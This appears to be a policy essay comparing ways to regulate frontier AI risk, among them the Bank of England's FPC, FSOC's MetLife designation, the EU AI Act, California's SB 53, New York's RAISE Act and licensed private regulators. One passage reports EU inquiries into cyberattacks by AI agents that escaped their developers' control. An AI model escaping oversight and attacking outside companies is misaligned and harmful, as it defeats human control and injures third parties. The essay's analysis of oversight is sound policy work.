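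If evaluators discovered a grave danger two days before a release, the CMA would have to act before anyone could complete a cost-benefit analysis. Parliament could let the CMA impose a temporary hold of, say, 14 days on the written advice of the UK AI Security Institute. The hold would lapse unless the tribunal extended it after hearing from the developer, and the state would compensate the developer if the tribunal found that the CMA had no reasonable basis for it. Compensation would make the CMA more careful, but the tribunal should judge the decision by what the CMA knew at the time, because most justified holds on a 1-in-100 danger would end with no disaster and no evidence that one would otherwise have happened.

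## No-fault powers built for systemic risk in finance and AI

Bank regulators already make careful firms take extra precautions to protect people who aren't the firms' customers, which would be hard to do through a market investigation into AI.

Suppose ten banks own the same kind of bond and its price falls. Each reduces its risk by selling, but if all ten sell at once, the price collapses and they all lose money. They then lend less, and a company that never dealt with any of them may have to lay off staff. In a 2012 consultation, the UK government argued that individually sound-looking firms can together endanger the system, and that no British authority had been responsible for that kind of risk before the financial crisis.

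### Britain's Financial Policy Committee

Parliament gave the job to a new body inside the Bank of England, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC). According to the Bank of England's *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*, its members are six of the Bank's executives, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), five external members and a non-voting Treasury representative.

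The FPC's main tool is setting how much capital banks must hold. Capital is the money that a bank's owners lose before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. Suppose a bank has lent £100 billion to property developers and holds £10 billion of capital against those loans. If it loses £11 billion on them, it is insolvent. If the FPC had raised the requirement from 10% to 12%, the bank would have survived with £1 billion left. A bank might be reluctant to hold the extra £2 billion if its rivals did not, because capital is expensive and they could offer cheaper loans. A requirement on all banks removes that worry, and a common testing rule would do much the same for AI developers.

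Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, a direction from the FPC involves four steps:

1. The Treasury names a type of measure in an order, and both Houses of Parliament approve it. In an emergency the order can take effect first, but it lapses after 28 days without their approval.
2. The FPC publishes a policy on how it will use the measure, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.
3. The FPC directs the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, to apply the measure to all the firms it regulates or to a class of them. It cannot single out one firm.
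4. The regulator must comply as soon as reasonably practicable, and report back. The FPC can recommend a method and a deadline but cannot impose them.

The FPC can revoke a direction at any time. It also sets one capital requirement itself, the countercyclical buffer, which it can raise when lending is growing dangerously and cut in a crisis. In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, it cut the buffer from 1% to zero, effective immediately. Increases normally take effect after a year.

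The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) can act without showing that a bank did anything wrong or that competition is weak. Parliament approves the kinds of measure in advance, and the committee's experts then choose the level. This would suit AI better than a new investigation each time models improve, but two differences make the arrangement hard to copy. The first is that the FPC can only direct a regulator to use powers it already has. The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory powers over developers, so a similar committee for AI would have no regulator to direct.

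The other difference is that capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, so the FPC can make banks safer without predicting the next crisis. A test for biological risks, by contrast, does nothing to stop a cyberattack, so an AI committee would have to know much more about what might go wrong.

### How the United States singles out a firm

The American Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings together the main financial regulators under the Treasury Secretary, can single out a company, which the FPC cannot do. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets FSOC place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if it finds that the company's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten US financial stability. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) explains that this requires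 a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary's.

A designated company faces stricter rules on matters such as capital, borrowing and risk management. It need not have broken any rule.

FSOC designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014 by nine votes to one. FSOC had told MetLife 17 months earlier that the company was under consideration, and MetLife had since submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge rescinded the designation.

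The judge, Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, found three things missing:

- **Likelihood.** In its published guidance, FSOC had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife it assumed the distress and studied only the consequences, while denying that it had changed its approach.
- **Size of the harm.** FSOC added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife without estimating what they would actually lose. It noted, for example, that holders of $30.6 billion in one type of MetLife-backed security "could sustain losses". It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, the assets that creditors could keep if MetLife failed to pay.
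- **Cost.** FSOC refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. MetLife had argued that the cost could run to billions of dollars and make it weaker, and FSOC had not answered.

FSOC replied that creditors who seized and sold collateral could push down prices and hurt other firms. That is plausible, but as Collyer pointed out, FSOC had not estimated that effect either.

### What MetLife implies for AI

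Suppose a regulator wants to place one developer under special supervision, at a cost of £10 million a year, because 400 hospitals depend on its model. A failure could cost each hospital £2 million, or £800 million in total. If the chance of a failure is 1 in 50 a year, the expected annual loss is £16 million, and supervision looks worthwhile if it would prevent most failures. But if 300 of the hospitals could switch to a backup without serious loss, the expected loss falls to £4 million. To justify the cost, the regulator would have to show that supervision also protected other people.

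The ruling does not mean that a regulator must always prove a disaster is likely. Collyer's point about likelihood rested on FSOC's own guidance, which FSOC could have changed if it did so openly and gave reasons. Her point about cost rested on the wording of the Dodd-Frank Act and a recent Supreme Court case about power plants. A British court would apply different law, and a ruling by one American trial judge does not bind other American courts. But regulators can still learn from the case to publish their method first, follow it, and estimate the harm in numbers, even if the ranges are wide.

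FSOC has repeatedly changed its position on the first and last of her points. In 2019 it committed to assessing both likelihood and cost. Its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) dropped both commitments, on the grounds that financial crises are too unpredictable for a useful cost-benefit analysis and that officially assessing a company's chance of failing could start a run on it. In March 2026 FSOC proposed restoring both, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) connects with the MetLife ruling. FSOC was still working on the final text in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of its meeting.

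The worry about a run hardly applies to AI. An insurer will fail if enough creditors read that it may fail and demand their money, but a model does not become more dangerous when a regulator publishes an estimate of its risk. The problem of unpredictability is worse for AI, since financial regulators at least have past crises to study.

In a sensible compromise, the 2026 proposal would have FSOC examine what could cause a company's distress without having to find that distress was reasonably likely. FSOC would estimate the likelihood numerically where possible and use ranges for costs and benefits where appropriate. It would also look first at risky activities across the industry, partly to avoid distorting competition by regulating one company and not its rivals. Avoiding that distortion matters even more when AI developers are racing each other. If a regulator slowed one of three leading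 developers, the other two could pull ahead, and the danger might not fall much.

However, FSOC has not designated a company for over a decade, and it has lifted its earlier designations or lost them in court, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. This may partly reflect safer companies and changes of government. But these tests could also make a power to act against rare disasters almost unusable, because every use requires a detailed case against one firm.

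### Safety duties on AI developers

The new AI safety laws avoid that problem by setting a threshold and applying duties to every developer above it. The authorities do not have to show that a particular developer is dangerous, and a developer pays a penalty only if it breaches a duty.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
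| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mainly the same large developers | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

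The EU's AI Act goes furthest, because it requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over an AI system. The Act therefore covers harm to hospital patients, for example, even if the hospital never bought the model.

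The Commission's AI Office can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million and one with €100 million up to €15 million.

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so.

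By October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped their control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 4 December, the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried a report that the two companies were expected to face EU investigations over incidents in the summer. No fine appears to have followed yet.

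Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One difficulty with in-house models is that the Act's duties apply to models a developer places on the EU market. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exclude a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. An agent that breaks out and attacks a European company would be hard to describe as purely internal, but its developer might argue that it never put the model on the market.

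California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for handling catastrophic risk, rather than meet a safety standard set by the law. A cautious developer could therefore bind itself more tightly than a careless one. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The $1 million penalty is small for the largest companies, equal to 0.01% of $10 billion in revenue. It is unclear whether the state's Attorney General has yet asked a court to impose a penalty.

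SB 53 does cover catastrophic risk from models that developers use internally, which a market investigation almost certainly could not. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of this risk. They must also report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues, but this protection does not seem to cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

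The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with duties similar to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will oversee the law.

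Both state laws are less secure than the EU's because President Trump told the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. Britain has no comparable law, and the government's legislative programme of May 2026 included no AI bill.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another route in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical skill and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves lack accountability to the public. Under their plan:

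1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every AI developer must hire one of them and obey its rules.
4. The government checks the private regulators and can take away their licences.

The private regulators would compete for customers, which should encourage them to find cheaper and better ways to make AI safe. One might monitor a model's activity continuously, while another might rely on long tests before release. The plan would also pay for expertise that governments struggle to hire.

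The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent lenient regulation by removing the licence of any regulator that misses its targets.

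Judging private regulators by their results works well when failures are common. If one regulator's customers had 50 data leaks a year and another's had five, the government could see which was doing its job. Catastrophes are rare, so two regulators could both have clean records for decades even if one was ten times as careless as the other. The government would then have to inspect their methods, which would take much of the expertise that relying on private regulators was supposed to make unnecessary.

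A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a less ambitious version. It would have let developers volunteer for certification by approved private bodies and gain some protection in lawsuits, but it stalled that year.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Speed | Expertise | Whose harm counts | How it adapts | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British market investigation | Up to 46 months with the preceding study | Economics, law and business | Customers | Formulas and later directions within an order | Independent panel, consultation, judicial review |
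| Financial Policy Committee | Days in a crisis, if Parliament has approved the measure | Central bankers and financial regulators | Anyone a financial crisis could hurt | New directions at any time | Parliament's approval, published policies, no orders against a single firm |
| FSOC designation | 17 months for MetLife | Financial regulators | The wider American economy | Yearly review of each designation | Two-thirds vote, hearing, court review |
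| EU AI Act | Weeks for a request for information, untested for fines | AI Office, with a panel of 60 independent experts | The public | The Commission can change the threshold or designate more models | Right to reply, and courts that can change a fine |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Hours or days for incident reports | Mostly the developers' own | The public, if the harm is very large | Mostly new legislation | Courts decide on penalties |
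| Licensed private regulators | Untested | Specialist companies | Whatever the government specifies | Each regulator updates its own methods | Government can revoke a licence |

The AI Act's safeguards are still new. Under the draft procedure described in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, a developer would have at least 14 days to answer the Commission's case, compared with at least 21 days in a British market investigation. The answer could be no longer than 50 pages, and the Commission could reopen a closed case at any time.

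New legislation can be as fast as a market investigation. California's SB 53 took effect less than a year after it was introduced, although the governor had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. The EU took more than five years to get from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to enforcement against frontier AI developers. But once a safety law is in force, its regulator can act on a new model without proving again that the whole market has a problem.

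### What a market investigation would add

Where a safety law exists, a market investigation would mainly help explain why developers fall short. The AI Office can ask whether one company tested its model properly, while an inquiry group could look for the effects of rivalry across the industry and address the terms on which developers hire evaluators.

This advantage is largely theoretical for now. The Commission has no general market investigation power like Britain's, so a national authority such as Germany's would have to act, and its legal test is poorly suited to racing between AI developers. An order could also conflict with the safety law, for example by requiring a developer to publish something that the AI Office had agreed to keep confidential.

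A market investigation could create some binding duties where Britain has none, but they would have to serve customers' interests. The duties would also add less information than they would have a few years ago, because a British bank can already read the safety reports that developers publish in California, and it often buys the same model that the AI Office can test in Brussels. An order from the CMA would be most useful if it made those reports comparable.

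For racing, Parliament would do better to copy the Financial Policy Committee model. Parliament could approve a short list of measures for all frontier developers, such as a minimum period of outside testing, and let a committee of experts set the level of each. The testing period might normally be two weeks, rising to six after a sudden jump in capabilities. A new regulator would have to enforce the measures, and the committee would need to know how long useful tests take and how much delay costs. A CMA market study could collect that evidence within a year, while Parliament was still debating the bill.
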